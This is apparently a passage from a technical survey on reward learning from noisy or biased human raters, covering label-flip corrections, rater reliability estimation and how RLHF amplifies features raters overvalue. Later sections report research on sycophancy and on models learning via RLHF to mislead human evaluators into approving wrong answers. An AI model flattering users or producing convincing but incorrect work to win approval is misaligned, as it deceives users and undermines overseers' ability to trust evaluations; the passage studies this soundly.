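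They tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate sentiment model supplied the true reward. DPO's average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the flipped ones. With the flipped labels, the corrected loss averaged 0.99, while an older "conservative" loss, which adds the εL(l, w) term instead of subtracting it, averaged 0.83. In the example with A and B, the conservative loss would move the estimate in the wrong direction, from 69% to 62%.

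None of this corrects a consistent error. The formula assumes that flips are equally likely on all pairs, so any preference that remains after allowing for them counts as genuine. For the mistaken rater, who picks B 73% of the time, applying the formula at ε = 0.2 gives an estimated true preference for B of 89%, which doubles the learned gap in B's favour from 1 to 2. To recover the true preference for A, a developer would have to enter a flip rate of 86% for this pair and a different rate for others. Working out those rates requires knowing which answers are better, which is what the comparisons were supposed to reveal.

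### Newer methods and their limits

Even for random errors, developers seldom know the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that they say tolerates too high a guess. Apart from a constant, it is

−ln[(1 − ε)σ(r(w) − r(l)) + εσ(r(l) − r(w))]

This is maximum likelihood applied to the recorded labels, including the flipped ones. With the right ε and unlimited data, it gives the same answer as the correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. However, the more strongly a label contradicts the learned reward, the closer its influence falls to zero under the new loss. Under the older correction, every label keeps a minimum influence, which at ε = 0.4 is twice the maximum under ordinary DPO.

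Wang and colleagues tested UDPO, their version of DPO, on Llama-3.2-3B with the HH data and with TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-5, as judge, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's. rDPO is the correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

| Method | HH, 0% flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% flips | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
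| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

All three robust methods clearly beat DPO when labels are noisy, and UDPO is usually the best. They also beat DPO when no labels are deliberately flipped, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors already in the data. All the added flips were random, so these results do not show how the methods handle consistent errors.

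The tolerance for high guesses depends on the strong assumption that raters would always choose the better answer if there were no noise. In the running example, even a rater who knows θ picks A only 82% of the time. If a developer assumes 40% flips when the true rate is 20%, the new loss can fit at most 60% of choices going to A. The actual share is 69%, so the fit pushes the gap between A and B towards infinity. It still ranks A above B, but it treats a moderate preference as certain.

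Wang and colleagues extend their result to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, provided every rate is below ½. The mistaken rater's errors on the A/B pair amount to a flip rate of 86%, well above that limit.

Symmetric losses remove the need to know the flip rate ε. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds on earlier work on classification with wrong labels. A loss is symmetric if L(w, l) + L(l, w) is constant. The average loss under random flips is then (1 − 2ε)L(w, l) plus a constant, so the best solution is the same as with clean labels. However, the usual symmetric losses recover only which answer is better, not by how much.

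Ordinary training can also work despite many random errors if good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove this for a family of methods that includes DPO, assuming that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form separate, compact clusters. The model then misranks almost no new pairs until the flip rate ε is close to ½, and this threshold moves closer to ½ as the amount of data grows. If the clusters are less distinct, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% then requires about nine times as many comparisons.

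Im and Li checked the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about particular behaviours. The distance between the average representations of the two kinds of statement was 18.3 for a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between parties who cannot communicate) and 5.1 for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the first topic than on the second. They found similar trends when errors were more likely on close calls, as they are with a low β. Their theory assumes that labels are right more often than wrong, so it does not cover a rater who is usually mistaken.

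Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program for finding suspect labels. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH and 47.8% of SHP. Im and Li cite noise estimates of a little over 25% for HH. If a quarter of HH's labels are already wrong at random, flipping a random 40% of all its labels raises the error rate to 45%. Even a perfect model would agree with only 75% of test labels that had the original error rate of a quarter. This may partly explain why the best Pythia model scored only 66.8%.

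Pan and colleagues object to corrections that use a single flip rate, because raters make more errors on ambiguous prompts than on clear ones. Their own method, SelectiveRM, drops a chosen share of the examples, mainly those whose ratings conflict with the ratings of similar texts. This suits isolated mistakes. But if raters consistently overvalue polish, similar polished answers will all have inflated ratings, and the correctly rated examples will be the most likely to look out of place. Cleanlab has much the same problem, since it flags labels that contradict a trained model's predictions, and a model trained on the raters' choices learns their consistent errors too.

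## Estimating a rater's competence from the ratings

Programs such as Cleanlab look for suspect labels one at a time. A developer could instead judge how far to trust each rater by estimating β and λ from that rater's choices.

### Why choices alone cannot fix β

In the choice formula, β multiplies a gap computed from ϑ, so the two affect choices only through their product, βϑ. The mistaken rater with β = 1 and ϑ = (0.5, 1.5) makes every choice with the same probability as a rater with β = 2 and ϑ = (0.25, 0.75). More comparisons improve the estimate of βϑ but never separate β from ϑ. They do reveal the ratio of the weights, so the developer can learn that this rater counts polish three times as much as correctness.

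Asking the same questions twice also can't separate β from the scale of the weights. The repeat rates in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that the gap behind a "much better" rating was about twice the gap behind a "slightly better" one, but doubling β and halving every weight would give the same repeat rates.

To estimate β, the developer has to fix the scale of ϑ in some other way. One convention is to scale every rater's weights to length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Before scaling, the mistaken rater's weights have length 1.58 and θ has length 2.06. If two raters with these weights both have β = 1, their estimated β values would be 1.58 and 2.06, because the developer cannot tell from choices whether a rater is more deliberate or cares more strongly about the same things.

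*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with a similar problem. In its model, each answer's score has an average and a spread, and multiplying all of these by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The paper's solution is to also use the chance that a single answer clears each of two fixed quality thresholds. If an answer clears a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, its score must have an average of 1 and a spread of 1. Judgments against thresholds like these could also fix the scale of ϑ, but if they come from the same rater, they don't show whether the weights are right.

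### Two ways to estimate β

Agnihotri and colleagues fix the scale through their prior beliefs about θ and through λ, which ties ϑ to θ. They propose two ways to estimate β, one of which is maximum likelihood, applied here to β instead of the scores. They estimate β first and then treat it as known, because estimating it jointly with θ and ϑ would make the loss non-convex, so it could have several separate low points.

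β is easy to calculate if the rater is known to judge by θ. A rater who picks A over B 57% of the time, when the true gap is 1.5, has a β of ln(0.57/0.43)/1.5, or about 0.2. But the estimate is badly wrong for a rater with other weights. Suppose the mistaken rater has β = 5 and compares all three pairs of answers equally often. If the developer assumes that this rater judges by θ, maximum likelihood gives a β of about 0.22, and the developer mistakes the effect of the wrong weights for randomness in the rater's choices.

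This wrong diagnosis can still be useful, because a low β makes the learner give the ratings less weight. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases and improve the learned reward, and that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

The other method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. Agnihotri and colleagues estimate β as c/H, where H is the entropy of the actions in the offline data and c is a constant the developer must choose. A rater with a low β spreads their choices more evenly, which raises H. The table applies this formula to each answer's share of the wins when raters compare all three pairs equally often.

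| Rater | A's share | B's share | C's share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ, β = 5 | 36% | under 1% | 64% | 0.65 |
| Knows θ, β = 0.2 | 35% | 28% | 37% | 1.09 |
| Judges by ϑ = (0.5, 1.5), β = 5 | under 1% | 36% | 64% | 0.67 |

The entropy separates the hesitant rater from the deliberate ones, and it is nearly the same for the two deliberate raters even though one ranks the wrong answer B above the correct answer A. It is also a crude measure of β. The estimates for the raters who know θ differ by a factor of only 1.7, although their true β values differ by a factor of 25. Even a rater who chose at random would get an estimate above zero, because the entropy of three answers cannot exceed 1.10.

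Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) set λ to 10,000 in their simulations, so that the simulated rater practically knew θ. Their learner did worse with either estimate than with the true β, but better than a learner that ignored the offline data.

### Why one rater cannot reveal λ

Agnihotri and colleagues admit that λ cannot really be estimated. It describes the spread of the bell curve that a rater's estimate is drawn from, and one environment provides only one draw. Even a developer who knew both θ and ϑ would have only a single pair, so the variance of the estimate of λ could be infinite.

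In the running example, the mistaken rater's errors are −1.5 for correctness and +1 for polish, which give a maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.78 for λ. With only two errors, the estimator's variance is infinite, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 1.5. More features would help, because each adds an error to the sample. With 20 features and independent errors of the same typical size, the estimate would usually be within about 16% of the true λ. These calculations assume that the developer knows θ, but a developer who knew θ would have little need for the rater. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that an exact λ is unnecessary because their algorithm tolerates a wrong value.

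### What more raters add

Several raters supply several draws. Suppose there are M raters, each of whose errors in a given weight has variance 1/λ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(1/λ²) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls as 1/M. With λ = 2 and M = 25, the variance is 0.25/25 = 0.01. If ρ is 0.3 instead, the variance is 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.7/25) = 0.082, about the same as with three independent raters, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.075.

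Comparing the raters with one another doesn't reveal this problem. At a correlation of 0.3, each rater's error has a shared part, with variance 0.075, and an individual part, with variance 0.175. The shared part moves all the estimates together, so only the individual part shows up as disagreement. A developer who treated the disagreement as the whole error would estimate λ at 2.4, which is not far off, but would put the variance of the average at 0.007, when the true value is nearly 12 times as large.

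Raters look more competent when their errors are more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance among their estimates is only 0.025, which suggests a λ of 6.3. But the true variance of their average is 0.226, only slightly below the 0.25 of a single rater.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

When raters make errors independently, the agreement between them can tell us a lot about how competent each one is. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for estimating this in 1979. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each correct label (such as "toxic"), the probability that the rater chooses each possible label. The method starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates every rater's matrix from that guess, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until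 the estimates stop changing much.

A simple case shows why this works without any correct labels. Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions and are right with probabilities a₁, a₂ and a₃, whatever the correct answer. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong. If P₁₂ is how often they agree, and their errors are independent, then

2P₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Write c₁₂ for the left-hand side, and likewise for the other pairs. The three equations give

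(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose annotator 1 agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Then c₁₂ and c₁₃ are 0.16 and c₂₃ is 0.04, so annotator 1 is right 90% of the time and each of the others 60%. The developer should side with annotator 1 even when both of the others disagree. The same agreement rates would also fit accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, so the developer has to assume that annotators are right more often than not.

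The result depends on the annotators making errors independently. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 are still right 60% of the time but now make exactly the same mistakes. They always agree, so c₂₃ becomes 1, while their agreement with annotator 1 stays at 58%. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for annotators 2 and 3, and 58% for annotator 1, who is actually the most accurate.

### REALM on real crowd labels

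Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while training a language model, so they don't have to settle on one label per item first. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = b × P(label according to the model) + (1 − b)/K

Here K is the number of possible labels and b is the annotator's reliability, which training adjusts along with the model. Labels from an annotator with a low b have little influence on the model.

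They tested the method on four datasets with real crowd labels. Workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks (WikiAttack), whether they were toxic, neutral or healthy (WikiToxicity), and whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative (SentPolarity). For GoEmotions, trained raters of similar quality labelled the emotions in Reddit comments. The table shows test accuracy in percent for Flan-T5-base, a language model with 250 million parameters. Ordinary training uses every label, regardless of who gave it.

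| Dataset | Ordinary, one label per item | REALM, one label per item | Ordinary, all labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| SentPolarity | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

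REALM's largest margin was 7.7 points, on WikiAttack with one label per item, where majority voting and Dawid–Skene have no multiple labels to combine. On WikiToxicity, majority voting scored 4.2 points below ordinary training on the unaggregated labels. Majority voting discards how divided the annotators were, and unreliable annotators can outvote reliable ones. The methods hardly differed on GoEmotions, as expected when there are no bad annotators to discount.

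These gains probably overstate what a typical project would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each training set from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. The study also used classification labels rather than preferences. A preference is a choice between two options, and the method estimates reliability poorly when there are only two possible labels. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, it estimated a reliability of 0.28 for a simulated annotator who was right 90% of the time.

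A rater's competence, b, is difficult to estimate from comparisons of only two options. In the running example, if A wins 69% of comparisons, the true gap might be 0.81 with b = 1, or 1.5 with b = 0.6. Comparisons of other pairs can help distinguish these possibilities, but only because random guessing compresses wide gaps more than narrow ones.

One result on PIQA seems to contradict the warning about shared errors. Two of the three simulated annotators were wrong 90% of the time, and ordinary training of the largest model reached only 26.3% accuracy. REALM reached 76.5%, close to the 77.8% that the model achieved with correct labels. Because each question has two options, reversing every label would fit the mixture equally well, so the labels alone could not show which annotator to trust. REALM probably succeeded because the language model had learned something about the right answers in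 its earlier training, which served as outside evidence.

### Preferences from many annotators

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real preferences from crowd annotators who compared simulated robots' movements. There were 100 annotators, or 10 for tasks such as closing a drawer. The reward model has four components, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given trajectory. One expert might reward a stable gait and another forward progress.

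Policies trained on this reward averaged 84.3 on walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same design with a single expert. On maze tasks the averages were 55.0 and 48.6. On the tasks with only 10 annotators, the success rates were 74.6% and 73.4%. Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators on the walking and running tasks while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and grew as they added more, which suggests that a single reward function fits many different criteria poorly.

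PrefMoE does not estimate any annotator's reliability. Its router takes the trajectory as input but not the annotator's identity, so the model predicts the same probability for two annotators who disagree about the same pair. If most annotators overvalue speed, one of the experts can learn to reward speed.

### Where experts and crowds disagree

Comparing a crowd with experts can reveal errors that the crowd shares. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) recruited 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The readers made 10,920 judgements comparing AI-written passages with passages by MFA-trained writers, all imitating well-known authors, without knowing which were which. The AI models wrote either from instructions and examples alone or after fine-tuning (further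 training) on an author's complete works. The table gives the results for writing quality, with agreement measured by κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred AI text, prompting only | about 27% | about 57% |
| Preferred AI text, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement (κ), prompting only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
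| Agreement (κ), after fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.12 |

General readers hardly agreed with one another about the prompted texts, but as a group they clearly preferred the AI's writing. Averaging over hundreds of them cancels their individual differences and leaves this shared preference, which is the opposite of the experts'. A developer could not have discovered this conflict with the experts from the general readers' choices alone. Whether the general readers' preference counts as an error depends on whether the developer wants to satisfy trained writers or the general public.

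Expert and lay readers seem to weight the same features differently. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled readers' preferences from measurable features of stories and found a cluster of mostly lay readers who prioritised features such as readability and varied vocabulary. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, clichés explained part of the MFA-trained readers' dislike of recognisably AI-written text. Fine-tuning removed many of these clichés, and both groups then preferred the AI text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between expert and lay preferences on quality from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. A panel can therefore share a bias that appears with one set of outputs but not with another.

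Crowd workers can also misread what they are judging. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers labelled replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. These data are also labels rather than preferences.

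Seniority is not a safe guide to expertise, though. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, had nine eye doctors compare answers by Google's medical AI system AMIE with answers by the doctors who wrote the 100 test cases. The raters did not know who had written which answer. Their preferences varied with clinical grade, but the most senior doctors, the consultants, were not the most accurate. Before seeing AMIE's analysis, consultants put the correct diagnosis first in 83% of cases, compared with 78% for fellows and 90% for residents, the most junior grade. With only three doctors per grade, these differences may reflect individuals more than seniority.

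Even an expert's overall preference can leave out something important, such as safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between two answers with their own safety ratings of those answers. Depending on the safety criterion, the chosen answer was rated no higher than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of choices. In 19.8% of choices, it was rated no higher on any criterion. Many of these cases may be ties, so they don't show that clinicians preferred dangerous answers, but they do suggest that a developer who cares about safety should ask raters about it separately.

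### Finding errors that everyone shares

To find an error that raters share, the developer needs evidence from outside the pool of raters, such as questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, hide such questions among ordinary comparisons and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. They recommend questions that have very certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks.

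Those criteria suit a search for careless raters, but a mistaken rater could still pass. For example, a question comparing A with C would not catch a rater who overvalues polish. The developer needs questions like A against B, where the more polished answer is the less correct one. At β = 1, a rater who knows θ gets 82% of these right and the mistaken rater gets 27%. With 20 such questions and a pass mark of 11, each would be misclassified less than 1% of the time. The source of the known answers also matters. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to help select their questions, and one trained on the crowd's preferences could introduce the crowd's shared errors.

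Comparing a rater's answers with an expert's is another way to estimate the rater's competence, but it can be inefficient for preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who either judges carefully or flips a coin, and points out that careful people can legitimately disagree. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer one answer and 40% the other. A careful rater and a careful expert will agree only 52% of the time, against 50% for a rater who flips coins. Telling these rates apart takes thousands of comparisons. Expert review is much more informative when knowledge settles the answer, such as whether a proof is valid.

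Later outcomes can also expose errors that raters and experts share. A program that raters preferred may crash, or test results may rule out a diagnosis that raters favoured. Such evidence often arrives too late for the current round of training, and qualities such as tone may have no later outcome to check the ratings against.

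## What the policy optimises when its raters are wrong

Without such outside evidence, a developer trains on whatever standard the raters used. If the raters consistently overvalue something, the learned reward scores it too highly, and training can make it more common in the policy's answers. Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. Their main example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false.

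### When training makes a behaviour more common

Pick any behaviour, and let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. The average of g is the rate at which a policy shows the behaviour. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(κr) and divides by Z, so the trained policy's rate is

average of (g × exp(κr)) / Z

where the average is over the starting policy's answers. Z is the average of exp(κr) over the same answers. Subtracting the starting rate gives

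change in rate = [average of (g × exp(κr)) − (average of g) × (average of exp(κr))] / Z

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and exp(κr), where r is the learned reward. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(κr) under the starting policy, whatever the reason for the correlation. Training can therefore make a habit more common even though no rater noticed it, if the habit tends to come with something the raters liked.

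The formula becomes simpler if we split the answers into two groups. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that show the behaviour, m₁ the average of exp(κr) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the others. Then

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

This amounts to saying that training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀.

In the running example, the behaviour is giving B, the wrong but polished answer. With the mistaken rater at β = 1, the learned reward for B is 1 point higher than for A (1.5 against 0.5 in the table), so m₁/m₀ is e^κ. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the odds of B become 2.7 to 1 at κ = 1 and 20 to 1 at κ = 3.

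| Optimisation strength | B's share | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| κ = 1 | 73% | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| κ = 3 | 95% | 1.45 | 0.57 |

The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that figure will think training is going well.

Stronger training produces more of B when the rater is mistaken, but more of A when the rater is merely hesitant. A rater who knows θ but has a β of 0.2 produces a learned gap of only 0.3 in A's favour. With enough data to estimate that gap well, A's share is 57% at κ = 1, 71% at κ = 3 and 82% at κ = 5, and the true reward rises from 1.25 to 1.36, 1.57 and 1.73 respectively. Hesitation shrinks the gap and κ multiplies it, so a developer can make up for a low β by training harder.

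Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) offers some protection. If the starting policy almost never gives the wrong answer, p is close to zero and training has little to amplify. But this protection weakens as κ grows. If B starts at 5%, its share reaches 13% at κ = 1 and 51% at κ = 3. It would have to start at around 0.1% to end up near 2% at κ = 3.

### Weak and strong optimisation

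When κ is small, exp(κr) is close to 1 + κr, and the change in rate is approximately

κ × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

Under weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. In the example, the weak-optimisation approximation predicts a rise of 2.5 percentage points at κ = 0.1, which is almost exactly right. At κ = 3 it predicts a rise of 75 points, which is impossible from a start of 50%.

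Average rewards can also wrongly predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while most correcting answers have a reward of 0 and a few have a very high one. Suppose a tenth of the correcting answers score 3. Correcting answers then average 0.3, which is below the average for agreement, and from an even start the share of agreement rises to 55% at κ = 0.5. But the exponential gives more weight to the few excellent corrections as κ increases, and at κ = 2 the share of agreement is only 15%. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers score extremely well, so a developer who compares only average rewards could expect sycophancy to fall and see it rise.

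Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in rate is N times the covariance of g and U^(N−1). This formula depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. If the learned reward scores B above A by any amount, best-of-N returns A only when all N draws are A. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, best-of-N returns B 75% of the time at N = 2 and 94% at N = 4. With enough data, a mistaken rater who is barely consistent therefore does as much damage as one who is highly consistent.

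### How comparisons come to favour agreement

Sycophancy depends on whether the learned reward is higher for answers that agree with a user's false belief or for answers that correct it. That depends on how raters choose when one answer agrees and the other corrects, not on how they choose between two answers of the same kind.

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately, the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer in each such pair equal the difference between the two answers' learned rewards. The average of these log-odds over all such pairs is the gap between the two groups' average rewards, so under weak optimisation sycophancy rises exactly when this average is positive.

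Raters can favour agreement in most pairs and still have negative average log-odds of choosing it. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers to a prompt are smooth, and raters prefer them to any correction 70% of the time. The other fifth are clumsy, and raters prefer them only 2% of the time. Raters then favour agreement in 80% of pairs and choose it in 56% of comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.85 for the smooth answers and −3.89 for the clumsy ones. The average is −0.10 because raters reject the clumsy answers so strongly, even though these are only a fifth of the total. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average can be negative even if raters choose the agreeing answer nearly every time.

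This concerns only the average reward, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Terrible answers lower a group's average but hardly affect a policy that has stopped producing them. In the example, agreement falls only if κ is below about 0.06. At κ = 1, it rises from 50% to 65%, because training drops the clumsy agreeing answers and keeps the smooth ones.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model at all. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They also show that this reversal cannot happen when the average log-odds favour agreement strongly enough. If every choice probability lies between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward must favour agreement whenever the average log-odds exceed 0.22. Raters who chose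 agreement 56% of the time in every pair would produce roughly that average.

Raters may prefer agreement to a correct answer because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't hold the user's belief themselves, or because they share the user's misconception. In both cases the rater's estimate ϑ gives weight to agreement with the user, which has no weight in θ. The bias is towards whatever the user thinks, so collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute would not remove it.

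If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters, but they did not test this.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing test sets and added a belief or a challenge from the user. In one prompt the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat, saying they think so but aren't sure. In others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

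In one experiment, researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward. This share was similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

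These reward models favoured correction on most prompts and agreement on a large minority. The exact share is uncertain, partly because the two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging style, and they did not control for length. Some prompts also involve no false belief, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are small, and developers of commercial systems often use much larger ones.

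Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the measured gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction on average. They drew answers from a different language model, this time without telling it to agree or correct, and applied best-of-N sampling. As N increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction.

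Some relationship was expected because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on deliberately agreeing and correcting answers carries over to answers a model produces on its own. The researchers also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. They compared only one pair of models, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

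Earlier work found that the effect depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) followed a 52-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly changed its factual answers to suit the user and adjusted its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, but how often it repeated a user's incidental mistakes showed no clear trend. This would be expected if raters reward some forms of agreement more than others, though the trends alone don't establish that.

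### A penalty for agreement

Finding better raters is the obvious remedy, but a developer may have to use the data it already has. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the learned reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They seek the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did.

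The right penalty follows from the odds. Subtracting c from the reward of each agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−κc). The odds of agreement stay where they started if m₁ × exp(−κc) = m₀, so

c = (1/κ) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. The penalty changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting answers. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary training would set them. In the example with smooth and clumsy answers, c is 0.63 at κ = 1, although a developer who looked only at average rewards would have concluded that no penalty was needed.

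If we treat B in the running example as the answer to penalise, c is 1 at every κ. That exactly cancels the mistaken rater's preference, so B's share stays at 50% and the true reward stays at 1.25. The policy gets no worse, but it doesn't learn to prefer A. A penalty of 2.5 would restore the true gap, but the developer would have to know θ to choose it.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. With this single penalty, agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

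Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The detector could be another language model or a small classifier, but people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement. Training would also favour any answer that agrees in a way the detector misses. The developer must also know that the user's belief is false, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. Establishing that a belief is false is easy for test questions with known answers and much harder for real conversations.

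Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran the closest experiment, using best-of-N sampling, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying they liked the poem, saying they disliked it, or giving no opinion. A sycophantic model gives warmer feedback when the user likes the poem.

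For UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, picking the best of more answers made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward but less sycophantic with the penalty. A second reward model, Starling-RM, did not favour sycophancy even without the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman considered at most 32 answers per question, all from an unchanged language model. Training could search much harder for answers that fool the probe, and they note that other researchers have found such probes brittle. They left for later work how much the penalty reduces general quality.

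### Raters without time to check

A rater who wants only correct answers can still make consistent errors without enough time to check them. If the lack of time makes the rater's choices more random, it lowers β. But the rater may instead judge answers by how convincing they look, in which case ϑ gives weight to features such as confident wording and impressive quotations. By the same theorem, training will then make answers more convincing whether or not they are correct.

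Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, which are old and small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading test, by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a collection of programming challenges.

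The researchers used two reward models for QuALITY. One was task-specific and trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of APPS programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

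Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, a false approval is a verdict of "correct" on a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
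|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
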